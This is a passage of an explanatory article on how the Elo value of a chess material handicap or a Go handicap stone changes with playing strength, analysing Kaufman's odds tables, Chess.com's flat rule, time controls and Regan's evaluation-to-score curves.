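# How the rating value of a material handicap changes with skill

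## What the rating value of a handicap means

A handicap in a board game is a change to the starting position that gives the weaker player a head start. In chess, the stronger player usually starts without one of their own pieces, which can be a pawn (the least valuable piece), a knight, a rook or, at the extreme, the queen. Chess players call this giving material odds, and they call the stronger player the odds giver and the weaker player the odds receiver. In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and puts two or more stones on the empty board before White's first move.

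Odds were common in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century chess, when masters played amateurs for money and the amateur needed some chance of winning. They also served as the game's first rating system, in which a "rook player" was someone who needed a rook's start against a master. Numerical ratings now serve that purpose. How many rating points does a missing knight in chess or an extra stone in Go offset, and is the number the same for beginners, masters and machines?

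### From ratings to scores and back

An Elo rating, named after the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength. Only the difference between two ratings has a use, and its use is to predict a score. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a draw as one half, so a player's expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score E is

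E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The 400 sets the size of a rating point. Berg writes in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76, so the stronger player should score 76%.

Measuring a handicap requires the same formula run backwards, from a score to a rating difference:

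D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

Suppose the odds receiver scores 64% over a long match. Dividing 0.64 by 0.36 gives 1.78, the logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and 400 times 0.25 is 100 points.

In its regulations, the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) converts scores with a printed table that differs slightly from the formula at high scores.

| Expected score | Points by the formula | Points in the table of FIDE |
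|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 64% | 100 | 102 |
| 76% | 200 | 202 |
| 91% | 402 | 383 |
| 99% | 798 | 677 |

The disagreement comes from the choice of curve. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, gives an example with three players in a game without draws. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the logistic curve (the formula above) predicts that A beats C in 94.1% of games, while a normal distribution, apparently Elo's original suggestion, predicts 95.4%. Labelle does not know which is right. The choice hardly matters for small handicaps, but it does for large ones, and so does luck. On the logistic curve, a receiver who scores 99% instead of 98% adds 122 points to the apparent value of the handicap. If the receiver wins every game, the formula gives no finite value, and FIDE enters 800.

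Counting a draw as half a win also hides how often the receiver loses. A receiver who wins 64 games of 100 and loses 36 scores 64%, as does one who wins 28, draws 72 and loses none. Both results give the handicap a value of 100 points, though most people would say the second player had the safer advantage. Draws are more common among stronger players. Berg found that equally rated humans between 2,000 and 2,900 draw 35% to 55% of their games, with the share growing as ratings rise, and that equally rated chess programs above 2,900 draw between 46% and 84%. At that level, a handicap can nearly eliminate the receiver's risk of losing and still have a modest value in points.

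### The equal-player value and the break-even gap

The rating value of a handicap can be measured in two ways. The equal-player value comes from a match between two players of the same strength, one of whom gives the other the handicap. If the receiver scores 76%, the equal-player value is 200 points. The break-even gap is the rating difference between two unequal players at which, with the handicap, each expects to score 50%. Labelle's definition of a player who is "one pawn stronger" than another is of this second type, since it means that the stronger player can give up a pawn and still expect to score 50%.

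If a handicap were worth the same at every skill level, the equal-player match and the break-even match would give the same number, and a 200-point handicap would always cancel a 200-point rating lead. The numbers differ when the value changes with skill, because the players in the break-even match have different skill levels.

Labelle's own curve for the value of a pawn shows how. He fitted it to expert estimates and to the results of odds matches, "as best as I could", so its figures are better as an exercise than as a measurement. The curve is

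points per pawn = 26.59 × e^(R/1020)

where R is the average rating of the two players. Take someone rated 2,200:

- Against an equal, the average is 2,200 and the pawn is worth 230 points. That is the equal-player value.
- As the odds giver, this player breaks even against someone rated about 1,992. The average of the pair is then 2,096, where the curve puts a pawn at 208 points, which is just the gap between them.
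- As the odds receiver, the same player breaks even against someone rated about 2,461. The average is now near 2,331 and the pawn is worth 261 points.

A pawn "at 2,200" is therefore worth 208, 230 or 261 points, depending on whether 2,200 is the rating of the giver, both players or the receiver. The spread is much wider for bigger handicaps. Tripling the curve, as a rough approximation of a three-pawn handicap, gives an equal-player value of about 690 points at 2,200. The break-even gap is about 530 points for a giver at that rating and more than 1,300 for a receiver, who would need an opponent rated above 3,500, a level no human has approached. If the value fell with skill instead of rising, the order would reverse, and the giver's gap would be the largest.

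A claim that a knight is worth so many points "to a master" is therefore incomplete unless we know whether the master is giving the knight, receiving it, or playing another master. Some authors, including Labelle, avoid this choice by averaging the two players' ratings. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the giver's and receiver's skills matter equally, which may not be true.

The two measures also have different weaknesses. The equal-player value of a large handicap depends on the far end of the score curve, where the formulas disagree and a few games can change the estimate. The break-even gap avoids this, since a score of 50% means a difference of zero on any curve. But it relies on the rating gap between two players of very different strength, who may rarely meet. Berg analysed about 2.1 million human games and found that the underdog does better than the rating formula predicts.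 On his fitted line, a player rated 2,400 with the white pieces against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2,872, would perform like a player rated 2,573. Moving first accounts for only about 35 of those 173 extra points. Berg warns that the estimate is less reliable at such extremes. If a nominal gap of several hundred points behaves like a smaller one, human break-even gaps will be somewhat too large. Among chess programs, by contrast, Berg found that the favourite does better than predicted.

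His figure for the first move is the rating value of a very small handicap. Moving first, as White does, is worth about 35 points among humans rated 2,000 or more and about 39 among programs rated above 2,900. Anyone measuring a larger handicap has to alternate colours or correct for this advantage.

### Advantages in pawns

Most games are played without formal odds, but in nearly all of them one player has an advantage at some point, and those advantages are further evidence. A chess engine (a program that plays and analyses chess) estimates who is better and gives this evaluation in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +1.0 once meant an advantage equal to one extra pawn.

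According to the FAQ of Stockfish, a freely available engine, its evaluations now depend much less on counting material. Its developers have tied the scale to results, so that +1.0 is the advantage with which the engine has a 50% chance of winning and 0.0 means a nearly certain draw. They did this because the old scale had drifted. A change note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) records that the evaluation needed for a 50% chance of winning in self-play rose from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022. Studies that quote "one pawn" from a 2020 engine and from a 2023 engine therefore use different units.

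Nor does one evaluation imply one score. *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a post on the forum of a large chess website, sets the engine's scale beside the formula that the site uses to turn centipawns into winning chances for its members:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

At 100 centipawns this gives an expected score of 59%, which the inverse Elo formula converts to about 64 points. When Stockfish plays itself, the side with the same evaluation wins half its games and draws nearly all the rest, for a score of about 75%, or 191 points. The comparison is loose because the two scales come from different models, but it shows why the rating value of an evaluation depends on who is playing. Players differ in how well they convert good positions into wins.

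### One pool, one scale

Rating points have no meaning outside the group of players whose games produced them. FIDE calls its scale "an arbitrary one" in its regulations. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) explain in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* that ratings are calculated only from results between members of the system, so adding the same number to everybody's rating changes no prediction. If everybody improves equally, no rating moves. They argue that something like this happened recently. In 3.9 million tournament games, the share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to about 28% after it, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. Judged by the pattern of draws, a rating of 2,000 after the pandemic corresponds to 2,144 before it. If they are right that better engines raised the standard of play, the same rating can represent different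 levels of skill in an old odds table and a new one.

Shifting every rating by the same amount does little harm to a handicap estimate, because the shift cancels when one rating is subtracted from another. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, puts Chess.com ratings more than 200 points above FIDE's. If the difference were exactly 200 for everyone, the gap between any two players would be the same on both scales, and only the rating level attached to that gap would need correcting.

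Stretching or compressing the scale is worse, because it changes the gaps between players. According to the University at Buffalo notes, FIDE moved every rating between 1,000 and 2,000 into the range from 1,400 to 2,000 in March 2024, because its predictions for weaker players had become poor. A player rated 1,000 moved to 1,400 and a player rated 1,500 moved to 1,700, so the gap between them shrank from 500 points to 300 even though their skill had not changed. The break-even gap of a handicap that made their games even would also have shrunk by two fifths. Ratings above 2,000 did not change. A table on the old scale and a table on the new one could therefore show different trends with skill even if they were based on identical games.

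Online sites and engine lists have their own rating scales. Lichess, the site whose formula appears above, starts new members at 1,500, has a median rating close to that figure, and warns that ratings on different sites are not equivalent. Engine lists are based on games between programs. Berg's sample from one such list covers engines rated from 2,901 to 3,496 at 40 moves in 15 minutes, and a handicap study cannot assume that an engine rated 3,000 there is 200 points stronger than a grandmaster rated 2,800. Comparisons within one pool are therefore the safest evidence on how a handicap's value changes, while comparisons across pools show the direction of a trend more reliably than its size.

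### Ranks in Go

Go players had a handicap scale long before they had ratings, and they still use it. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur dan ranks go up to 7. The ranks are spaced by handicap, with one rank equal to about one stone, so a 3 dan should give a 1 dan two stones to give both players an equal chance. Professionals have a separate series of dan ranks with much smaller steps.

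Numerical ratings in Europe use this spacing. Every 100 points equals one traditional rank, according to the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System*. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* places an average 1 dan at 2,100 and a 1 kyu at 2,000, but spaces the nine professional ranks only 30 points apart, from 2,700 to 2,940. For a handicap of H stones, the federation's formula reduces the rating difference by 100 × (H − 0.5). The formula subtracts the half because Black also moves first in an ordinary game, where White receives points called komi in compensation. A "one-stone" handicap only removes most of the komi, which gives Black an advantage of about half a rank. Each further stone adds a full rank.

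A stone is therefore worth 100 European points by definition. It is more useful to measure how many Elo points one rank spans, which depends on how often a player beats someone one rank weaker without a handicap. In an example table based on an earlier version of its formula, the European Go Federation gives the weaker player a 29.5% chance against an opponent rated 100 points higher. The stronger player's expected score is then 70.5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 151 Elo points. The table applies to one level of play, and the federation adjusts the figure for others.

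### Rise, fall or stay flat

The question for both games is whether the value of a fixed handicap rises, falls or stays flat as the players get better.

If the rating value of a handicap were the same at every skill level, the number of rating points a knight offsets in a club game would also predict its effect in a world championship match. The equal-player value and the break-even gap would also be the same at every level.

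If the rating value of a handicap rises with skill, the same missing piece decides more games between strong equals than between weak ones, and a strong player needs a larger rating lead to make up for it than a weak one does. The natural explanation is that weak players make so many mistakes that an early advantage often changes hands. In Go, a rise would mean that a one-stone difference produces more predictable results near the top of the scale, so each rank there covers more Elo points.

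If the rating value of a handicap falls as skill rises, better players have found ways to make a material disadvantage matter less. In chess, one obvious way is to hold a draw, which earns the side with less material half a point. Go has no draws when the komi includes the usual half-point, so a fall there would need a different explanation.

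## Kaufman's odds table for human chess players

Larry Kaufman has probably published the most detailed estimates of what a material handicap is worth in games between humans, and in all of them the value rises with skill. Kaufman is an American grandmaster who has worked on chess engines, including Rybka and Komodo, and has played many odds games against his students. He estimated the effect in 2008, 2019 and 2024.

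### The value of a knight in 2008

In June 2008, Kaufman explained on a forum for Rybka users why a knight has no single value in rating points. He was still an International Master, a title just below grandmaster that players usually hold at a rating of about 2,400. A few days later, an editor copied his remark into Wikipedia's *Talk:Handicap (chess)/Archive 1*.

His starting point was his own play. He put himself at about 2,400 and thought that, when he gave a knight in fairly quick games, he broke even against students rated about 1,800. That makes the break-even gap 600 points. He then estimated the gap for other players:

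| Odds receiver | Odds giver | Break-even gap for a knight |
|---|---|---|
| International Master, about 2,400 | about 3,400 | about 1,000 |
| 1,800 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 1,400 | 1,800 | 400 |
| 1,100 | 1,400 | 300 |
| 900 | 1,100 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | slightly better | perhaps 50 |

By the Elo formula, a player with a 50-point lead should score 57% without a handicap, and one with a 1,000-point lead should score 99.7%. Kaufman was therefore claiming that removing a knight offsets only a slight advantage between small children, but gives a master an even game against an opponent who would otherwise almost certainly win. The 1,000-point figure cannot come from games between humans, because the player giving odds would have to be rated about 3,400.

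His reason was that weaker players are more likely to blunder "a piece or more". Much of the rating gap between two beginners probably comes from how often each leaves a piece where the other can take it. One such mistake by the opponent makes up for the missing knight, so the odds giver only has to be a little more careful. A master may go a whole game without losing a piece for nothing, and the giver then has to be good enough to win back the material by force or create problems that a master cannot solve.

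A contributor to *Chess: handicap by Elo*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, adds that strong players are also better at turning a small advantage into a won endgame. Both effects make the handicap worth more rating points as skill rises. The receiver's best plan is to exchange pieces, because an extra knight counts for more when few other pieces remain, but this only works for a player who can do so without losing any.

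### The quadratic rule of 2019

Kaufman returned to the subject after a forum member asked in *Human odds games* (koedem, 2019) whether anyone had worked out fair handicaps for games between humans. He answered with a ladder of handicaps for two players whose average rating is 2,000, each with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

| Handicap | Fair rating difference at an average of 2,000 |
|---|---|
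| Pawn | 100 |
| Pawn and move | 200 |
| Pawn and two moves | 300 |
| Pawn and three moves | 400 |
| Knight | 500 |
| Knight and move | 600 |
| Rook | 700 |
| Rook and move | 800 |

The odds giver normally plays White and moves first. "And move" means the giver takes Black instead, so the receiver gets the first move as well as the extra material. With "two moves", the receiver plays twice before the giver replies. Most of these steps are old. In *Rybka vs Meyer*, Kaufman lists six handicaps that players used in serious games in the mid-1800s, and five of them are on the ladder. The sixth is the exchange, in which the giver removes a rook and the receiver removes a knight.

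For players at other levels, Kaufman multiplied the whole ladder by the square of the average rating divided by 2,000:

fair difference = ladder value × (average rating / 2,000)²

At an average of 1,500, the multiplier is 0.75 squared, or 0.56, and a knight is worth 281 points. At an average of 3,000, the multiplier is 2.25, and a knight is worth 1,125 points.

The idea for the squared term came from koedem, who suggested that the relationship would have to be at least quadratic. Kaufman replied that a quadratic adjustment "feels about right". At an average rating of 3,000, the rule puts pawn and move at 450 points and pawn and two moves at 675, which he thought agreed well with games between engines and games between engines and top grandmasters. That supports the rule at the top of the scale, but he offered no similar check for players below 2,000, where most people play.

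The 2019 quadratic rule is steeper than the 2008 figures. As the two players' average rating rises from 1,000 to 2,100, the knight's value increases by a factor of 4.4 under the 2019 rule, compared with a factor of 3 in the 2008 figures, from 200 to 600 points.

### The table of 2024

Kaufman published the fullest version of his table in January 2024, in *Against All Odds* in the magazine *New in Chess*. It covers 25 handicaps, from the first move alone to a queen, a pawn and two moves. For players rated 1,600, 1,800 and 2,000, the table lists the opponent's rating that would make each handicap fair, both when the player gives the odds and when the player receives them. The ratings are Chess.com ratings for games with 10 minutes per player and 10 seconds added per move (10+10).

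In the knight row, a player rated 1,600 breaks even when giving the piece to someone rated 1,341, so the gap is 259 points. A player rated 2,000 can give a knight to someone rated 1,637, a gap of 363. The same player, as receiver, breaks even against someone rated 2,570, a gap of 570. Subtracting in the same way for a pawn and a rook gives these gaps:

| Player's rating | Gives pawn | Receives pawn | Gives knight | Receives knight | Gives rook | Receives rook |
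|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 72 | 77 | 259 | 349 | 329 | 488 |
| 1,800 | 87 | 95 | 307 | 442 | 389 | 635 |
| 2,000 | 105 | 117 | 363 | 570 | 456 | 846 |

Every column rises from top to bottom, and at each rating the receiver's gap is larger than the giver's, as expected when a handicap's value grows with skill. At 2,000, the two gaps differ by 12 points for a pawn and 390 for a rook.

In a normal game, a player rated 1,600 would be expected to score 82% against one rated 1,341, and a player rated 2,570 would be expected to score 96% against one rated 2,000. By Kaufman's estimate, both expected scores fall to 50% if the stronger player starts without a knight.

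The article has a separate list for Magnus Carlsen, whose rating Kaufman rounds to 2,900. Carlsen should break even when giving a pawn to a player rated 2,600, a knight to one rated 2,200 and a rook to one rated 2,000. A knight is therefore worth 700 points at his level, almost twice its value to a giver rated 2,000. Kaufman made a similar estimate in a 1999 article for *Chess Life*, where he thought that Garry Kasparov, then rated a little above 2,800, would have even chances at knight odds against a player rated 2,115.

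Kaufman's table covers three ratings, and he advises players below 1,600 or above 2,000 to "look for the same Elo difference" in it. Taken literally, this holds the value of a knight constant outside that range, but his own list for Carlsen shows that it keeps rising. The advice is a convenience for readers setting up a game, not a sound basis for estimating the trend.

### A nearly constant difference in 1/rating

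The 2024 table has a simple pattern, which shows up when the ratings are turned upside down. What follows is arithmetic on the published figures. For the knight in the 2,000 column:

1/1,637 − 1/2,000 = 0.0006109 − 0.0005000 = 0.0001109

1/2,000 − 1/2,570 = 0.0005000 − 0.0003891 = 0.0001109

The two gaps of 363 and 570 points are the same distance once each rating R is replaced by 1/R. If c is that distance, R the receiver's rating and G the giver's, then

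1/R − 1/G = c, and therefore G − R = c × R × G

The fair gap is proportional to the product of the two ratings. The next table repeats the calculation for all three columns and some larger handicaps. Its values are in millionths, so the knight's 0.0001109 becomes 110.9.

| Handicap | Gives at 1,600 | Gives at 1,800 | Gives at 2,000 | Receives at 1,600 | Receives at 1,800 | Receives at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
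| Pawn | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.7 | 28.7 | 27.9 | 27.6 |
| Knight | 120.7 | 114.2 | 110.9 | 111.9 | 109.5 | 110.9 |
| Rook | 161.8 | 153.2 | 147.7 | 146.1 | 144.9 | 148.6 |
| Two knights | 256.8 | 241.3 | 231.0 | 222.4 | 227.5 | 250.0 |
| Queen | 384.1 | 356.9 | 339.6 | 325.0 | – | – |

The pattern holds well for a pawn, whose value of c stays within about 7%, and fairly well for a knight and a rook. It fails when the receiver's rating is low. There c is larger, so the handicap keeps more of its value among weak players than a constant c would allow. The knight's constant from the 2,000 column predicts that a 1,600 player can give a knight to someone 241 points weaker, but Kaufman's figure is 259. For a queen, the prediction is 563 points and his figure is 609. The pattern also fails at the top of the scale, where it predicts that a 2,000 player who receives two knights needs an opponent rated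 about 3,720. Kaufman puts the opponent at 4,000, the rating he assigns to perfect play.

The list for Carlsen is a useful test because it lies outside the three columns. The constant predicts a gap of 706 points for the knight, and Kaufman lists 700. For the pawn it predicts 216, and he lists 300. He rounded that list to the nearest hundred, which explains only part of the pawn difference.

The pattern also depends on where the rating scale starts. Adding 200 to everyone's rating would leave predictions unchanged but alter every value of 1/R. The constant summarizes one table on Chess.com's scale and is not a law of chess.

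The 2019 rule is nearly the same as the quadratic rule, because the product of two ratings is close to the square of their average. For example, 1,637 × 2,000 is about 3.27 million, and the square of their average, 1,818.5, is about 3.31 million. The 2019 rule can therefore take the same form, with c equal to the ladder value divided by 2,000².

| Handicap | c in 2019 (millionths) | c in 2024, giver at 2,000 (millionths) | Change |
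|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 25.0 | 27.7 | +11% |
| Knight | 125.0 | 110.9 | −11% |
| Rook | 175.0 | 147.7 | −16% |

Kaufman kept the shape of the curve but changed the sizes of the handicaps. A knight was worth five pawns on the 2019 ladder, four in the 2024 table and about three by December 2025. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a report he wrote for the developers of Leela Chess Zero, gives the missing pawn a value of 1, a knight about 3, a rook about 4 and a queen about 8. He argued that the familiar values of 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen describe the endgame. In the starting position a rook sits in the corner behind its own pawns, and its extra strength shows only after exchanges open the board. koedem had noticed this when playing Komodo with an extra rook. The rook did little until he traded it for a smaller piece, which he could use at once. Kaufman replied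 that a rook is still the bigger handicap at every level.

At an average rating of 2,000, Labelle's curve values a pawn at 189 points, while Kaufman values it at about 110. The difference is partly because Kaufman removes the f-pawn, whose loss he evaluates at only 0.71 of a pawn. Their trends are closer. Between ratings of 1,600 and 2,000, the value of a pawn rises by 48% on Labelle's curve and by 56% under a quadratic rule. However, Labelle drew on expert estimates, so the two results may not be independent.

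Kaufman probably calculated most of the table's entries from a formula. In the same article he gives the knight an evaluation of 2.81, the rook 3.70 and the queen 7.95. Dividing c in the 2,000 column by the evaluation yields 39.0 millionths for the pawn, 39.5 for the knight, 39.9 for the rook and 42.7 for the queen. About 130 ratings in the table thus reduce, roughly, to 25 evaluations and one multiplier. A formula would also explain figures as exact as 1,341. If he used one, the regular rise across the columns follows from his assumption about skill rather than from separate observations.

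### 600 points or 442

For a receiver rated 1,800, Kaufman valued a knight at 600 rating points in 2008 and 442 in 2024. His 2019 rule gives the same receiver an opponent rated 2,334, a gap of 534 points. His estimate of the knight's value appears to have fallen by about a quarter between 2008 and 2024.

Most of that fall could come from the change in rating scale. Kaufman's own 2,400 in 2008 was presumably an over-the-board rating, while the 2024 table uses Chess.com's higher scale. Adding 200 to both 2008 ratings turns 1,800 and 2,400 into 2,000 and 2,600. In the 2024 table, a 2,000 player who receives a knight breaks even against a 2,570 player, so the two estimates then differ by 30 points instead of 158.

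Adding 200 points also works reasonably well at lower ratings. The pair rated 1,400 and 1,800 becomes 1,600 and 2,000, and the table has 1,600 against 1,949. The 2008 values remain slightly higher, by 30 to 50 points, but Kaufman rounded them to the nearest hundred, and the uniform shift of 200 is only an approximation. The time limits are not identical either, and the "untimed but reasonably quick" games in 2008 may have been slower or faster than 10+10.

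Kaufman's own playing strength is another source of drift. In 2019 he still used his own games as a yardstick, saying he would call anyone who broke even with him at knight odds an 1,800 player and anyone who needed a rook a 1,600 player. He was 71 by then and wrote that he had clearly declined over the past decade. If his strength fell while the 1,800 label stayed the same, the rating gap between him and the player he gave a knight shrank without any change in what a knight is worth.

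### Chess.com's flat rule

Chess.com's page *Odds Chess* describes a simpler method, a setting that automatically chooses the handicap when two members of different strength play. According to the page, the algorithm is "extremely complex", but roughly every 100 points of rating difference add one point of material. Its examples are a pawn for a gap of 117 points, a knight for 436 and a queen for 1,000. On the usual count of 1, 3 and 9 points, these work out at 117, 145 and 111 rating points per point of material, so the algorithm does not follow the rule exactly. The published rule does not depend on how strong the players are.

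Kaufman's 2024 table uses the same site's ratings, which makes the comparison unusually clean. A gap of between 440 and 500 points can call for very different handicaps:

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Gap | Kaufman's fair handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,134 | 1,600 | 466 | Two knights |
| 1,544 | 2,000 | 456 | Rook |
| 1,800 | 2,242 | 442 | Knight |
| 2,000 | 2,474 | 474 | Knight, but the giver gets an extra first move |
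| 2,400 | 2,900 | 500 | Pawn and two moves |

The last row comes from the list for Carlsen. A flat rule would give all five weaker players about the same help, which is too little for beginners and too much for masters if Kaufman is right. In Chess.com's own example, a 2,000 player gives a queen to a 1,000 player. Kaufman would expect a queen alone to be fair against someone rated 1,191, and even a queen, a pawn and two moves to be fair only against someone rated 1,092. A player 1,000 points below Carlsen is rated 1,900, and for that player Kaufman would choose odds between a rook and a queen for a knight.

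The flat rule is fairly accurate in the middle of the rating range. It values a knight at 300 rating points, which matches Kaufman's table when the player receiving the odds is rated a little under 1,500. Most casual players would not notice the error in a single game.

### Faster games need larger handicaps

The stronger player has to give more material when the players have less time. Kaufman estimated in 2024 that a three-minute blitz game needs about twice the handicap of a slow classical game between the same two players.

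Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains this by arguing that extra time helps the player who receives the odds. The receiver starts with a winning position and mainly has to avoid mistakes, which is easier with time to check each move, while the giver needs the receiver to make them. For any human who can beat the engine with an extra knight in slow games, there should be some faster time limit, which the post calls the "fair time control", at which the match becomes even.

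The effect is consistent with a handicap being worth more rating points at higher skill, because people play better when they have longer to think. Kaufman treats classical ratings as 200 points higher than those for 10+10, and blitz ratings as 200 points lower. The natural way to apply this is to adjust both players' ratings before consulting the table. For example, players rated 1,800 and 2,200 at 10+10 need a handicap of slightly less than a knight. In classical chess they count as 2,000 and 2,400, and the fair handicap falls to about two pawns and the move. In blitz they count as 1,600 and 2,000, and it rises to nearly a knight and the move.

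However, the blitz handicap is then only 1.5 times the classical one by the 1/rating arithmetic, not double. If the difference between blitz and classical were 600 points instead of 400, the ratio would be 1.8.

Kaufman reported a difference of about that size in 2025. At an event in Jerusalem, Leela Chess Zero gave a rook in 31 games to players who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and it performed like a player rated 2,321. In 59 blitz games against leading grandmasters, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, it had performed at 2,909. The engine played at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, so only the human players had more time. Kaufman rounded the difference to 600 points, compared it with the usual estimate that quality of play differs by 500 points between the two speeds, and concluded that odds play increases the effect of time.

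The conclusion is plausible, but these games cannot establish it. The measured difference is 588 points, and with so few games its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 70, so the 88 points above the usual estimate could easily be luck. The two groups of humans were also very different. Most of the players who had the extra rook in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and Kaufman thought their ratings were probably too low. If so, the engine played above 2,321 there, and the true difference between the speeds is smaller.

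Even the baseline is uncertain. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) gives a rule of thumb of 50 points per doubling of thinking time. Over 40 moves, the step from the blitz limit to the classical one is about 4.7 doublings, or some 230 points, which is less than half of the estimate that Kaufman calls standard. This conversion alone is likely to add an error of a hundred points or more to any comparison of odds results at different speeds.

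### Long experience and few recorded games

Kaufman's figures for ordinary players come mainly from his games with students. He has seen far more odds chess than almost anyone, and he has tested his impressions against people whose ratings he knew. But he has not published those games as a dataset, with ratings, time limits and results that others could check. His students were also used to playing him and to playing with extra material, so a stranger of the same rating might do worse.

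The matches Kaufman mentioned between well-known players are too short to fill the gap. Kasparov gave two pawns to the British businessman Terence Chapman in a four-game match in 2001 and won by 2½ to 1½. If he had lost one of the two games he won, he would have lost the match by the same score. Kaufman counted the handicap as about one and a half pawns because one of the missing pawns was at the edge of the board. He also recalled that Carlsen beat the International Master Lawrence Trent in blitz when giving two pawns and lost when giving a rook, but said he did not have the details.

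The evidence is even sparser at the bottom of the scale. Uri Blass, another contributor to the 2019 discussion, wrote that he could beat some children with only a knight, a bishop and his pawns against a full set of pieces. This supports the idea that a single knight hardly matters at that level. The children had no ratings, as he pointed out, so nobody can convert such games into points, and Kaufman's figure of 50 for an eight-year-old is an educated guess.

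At the highest ratings, the numbers come largely from engines. The Straight Dope thread gives grandmaster-level values of 450 points for pawn and move, 1,100 for a knight and 1,400 for a rook, based on a series of short matches against a leading program. Kaufman's quadratic rule gives 450, 1,125 and 1,575 at an average rating of 3,000. The thread does not name the matches, which may be among those Kaufman used to check his rule. He has also run engine self-play matches of about 400 games per handicap, far more than any human series, but those measure how engines convert an advantage.

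Pairing an engine with a human can change the estimated rating value of a handicap by hundreds of points. In *Some handicap results and conclusions*, lkaufman counted Komodo as 3,400 and thought that a human rated 2,000 by FIDE would need knight odds for an even match, with 45 minutes each and 15 seconds added per move. That is a gap of 1,400 points. His quadratic rule gives about 910 for a pair with the same average rating, and his 2024 table gives 570 for a receiver rated 2,000. The slower games account for some of the difference, and the separate rating scales of engines and humans probably account for much of the rest.

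These problems affect the size of the trend more than its direction. In the table, a knight is worth 200 points between players rated 900 and 1,100, and 600 points between players rated 1,800 and 2,400. If its true value were the same at every level, it would take a distortion far larger than FIDE's 2024 revision to produce that difference. The exponent of two is much less certain. Kaufman chose the square because it felt right, and his own figures from 2008 fit a power of about 1.5 better.

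## How well chess players at each rating convert an advantage

Few people record odds games, but chess databases contain many games at every rating in which one player got ahead. When a player rated 1,500 wins a knight on move 15 against another 1,500 player, the rest of the game is much like a game at knight odds between equals. Researchers can therefore use these games to check Kaufman's claim that material is worth more rating points to stronger players. They can measure the equal-player value by keeping only games between players with nearly the same rating.

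### From positions to a curve

The researcher first has an engine evaluate the positions in the games. Positions with similar evaluations go into one group, and the researcher works out the average score of the players who had that evaluation. On a graph, these averages form an S-shaped curve, and a logistic function usually fits it closely:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × v))

Here v is the evaluation in pawns, and a sets how fast the score rises with v. A player who is one pawn ahead scores 71% if a is 0.9 and 60% if a is 0.4. We call a the slope for convenience, although the gradient at the centre of the curve is a quarter of a.

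The Elo formula is also a logistic curve, so the two combine neatly. Putting this expected score into the inverse Elo formula gives

rating value = 400 × log10(e^(a × v)) = 173.7 × a × v

Doubling the slope therefore doubles the rating value of every advantage. If stronger players convert material more reliably, a should rise with rating.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has fitted such curves at many rating levels. He tests for cheating by comparing players' moves with an engine's, so he needs to know what an engine's evaluations mean for players of different strengths. His main data set, described in *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), has 2,926,802 positions from 48,416 games. It covers 36 levels, from 1,050 to 2,800 in steps of 50. At most levels both players were rated within 10 points of the level, but he allowed up to 25 where games were scarce.

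Regan counts each position twice, once for the player to move and once for the opponent. He does this because *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) found that humans in tournament games scored 2 to 3 percentage points less at the same evaluation when it was their turn. The paper's explanation is that the player to move has the first chance to blunder.

In *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (2016), Regan reports a slope for players rated 2,000, fitted to more than 100,000 positions, of 0.8921 with Stockfish 7 evaluations and 0.9330 with Komodo 10 evaluations. His curve also has a parameter, A, for how often a player throws away a completely won game, which he puts at about 0.025 for this level in his seminar notes *Value and Points Expectation* (2025). With A included, a 2,000 player who is one pawn ahead by Stockfish's evaluation scores 70%, equivalent to a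 rating lead of 147 points. Kaufman's table implies about 156 points per pawn of evaluation at the same rating, although he used Chess.com ratings and faster games.

A matters most for large handicaps. If players rated 2000 waste 2.5% of even their most winning positions, they can't score more than 97.5% on average with any lead, which is equivalent to a 636-point rating advantage under the inverse Elo formula. On this measure, even an extra queen is worth at most 636 points between two such players. Regan notes in *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) that weaker players waste more won games, so their ceiling is lower.

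The fit at 2,000 looks almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) above 0.9999999. Regan calls this partly a "swiz" in his notes, because positions from the same game are counted separately but share one result. His data set has about 60 positions per game, so 100,000 positions come from fewer than 2,000 games. In the 2014 paper, Regan and colleagues estimated that 41,000 moves carry about as much information as a poll of 1,200 people, which has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

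### How much the slope rises with rating

Regan's descriptions of the effect of rating seem to conflict. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), he wrote that the curve "flattens only a little" for two lower-rated players. In 2018, he wrote that an extra pawn matters little to a beginner, but that if Carlsen had an extra pawn, his challenger could start thinking about the next game. In his 2025 notes, he called the dependence of the slope on rating a "nasty problem".

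The remarks are easier to reconcile with some numbers. Suppose the slope is 0.8921 at 2,000 and rises with the square of the rating, as in Kaufman's 2019 rule. Leaving out A for simplicity, a lead of one pawn would then have these values:

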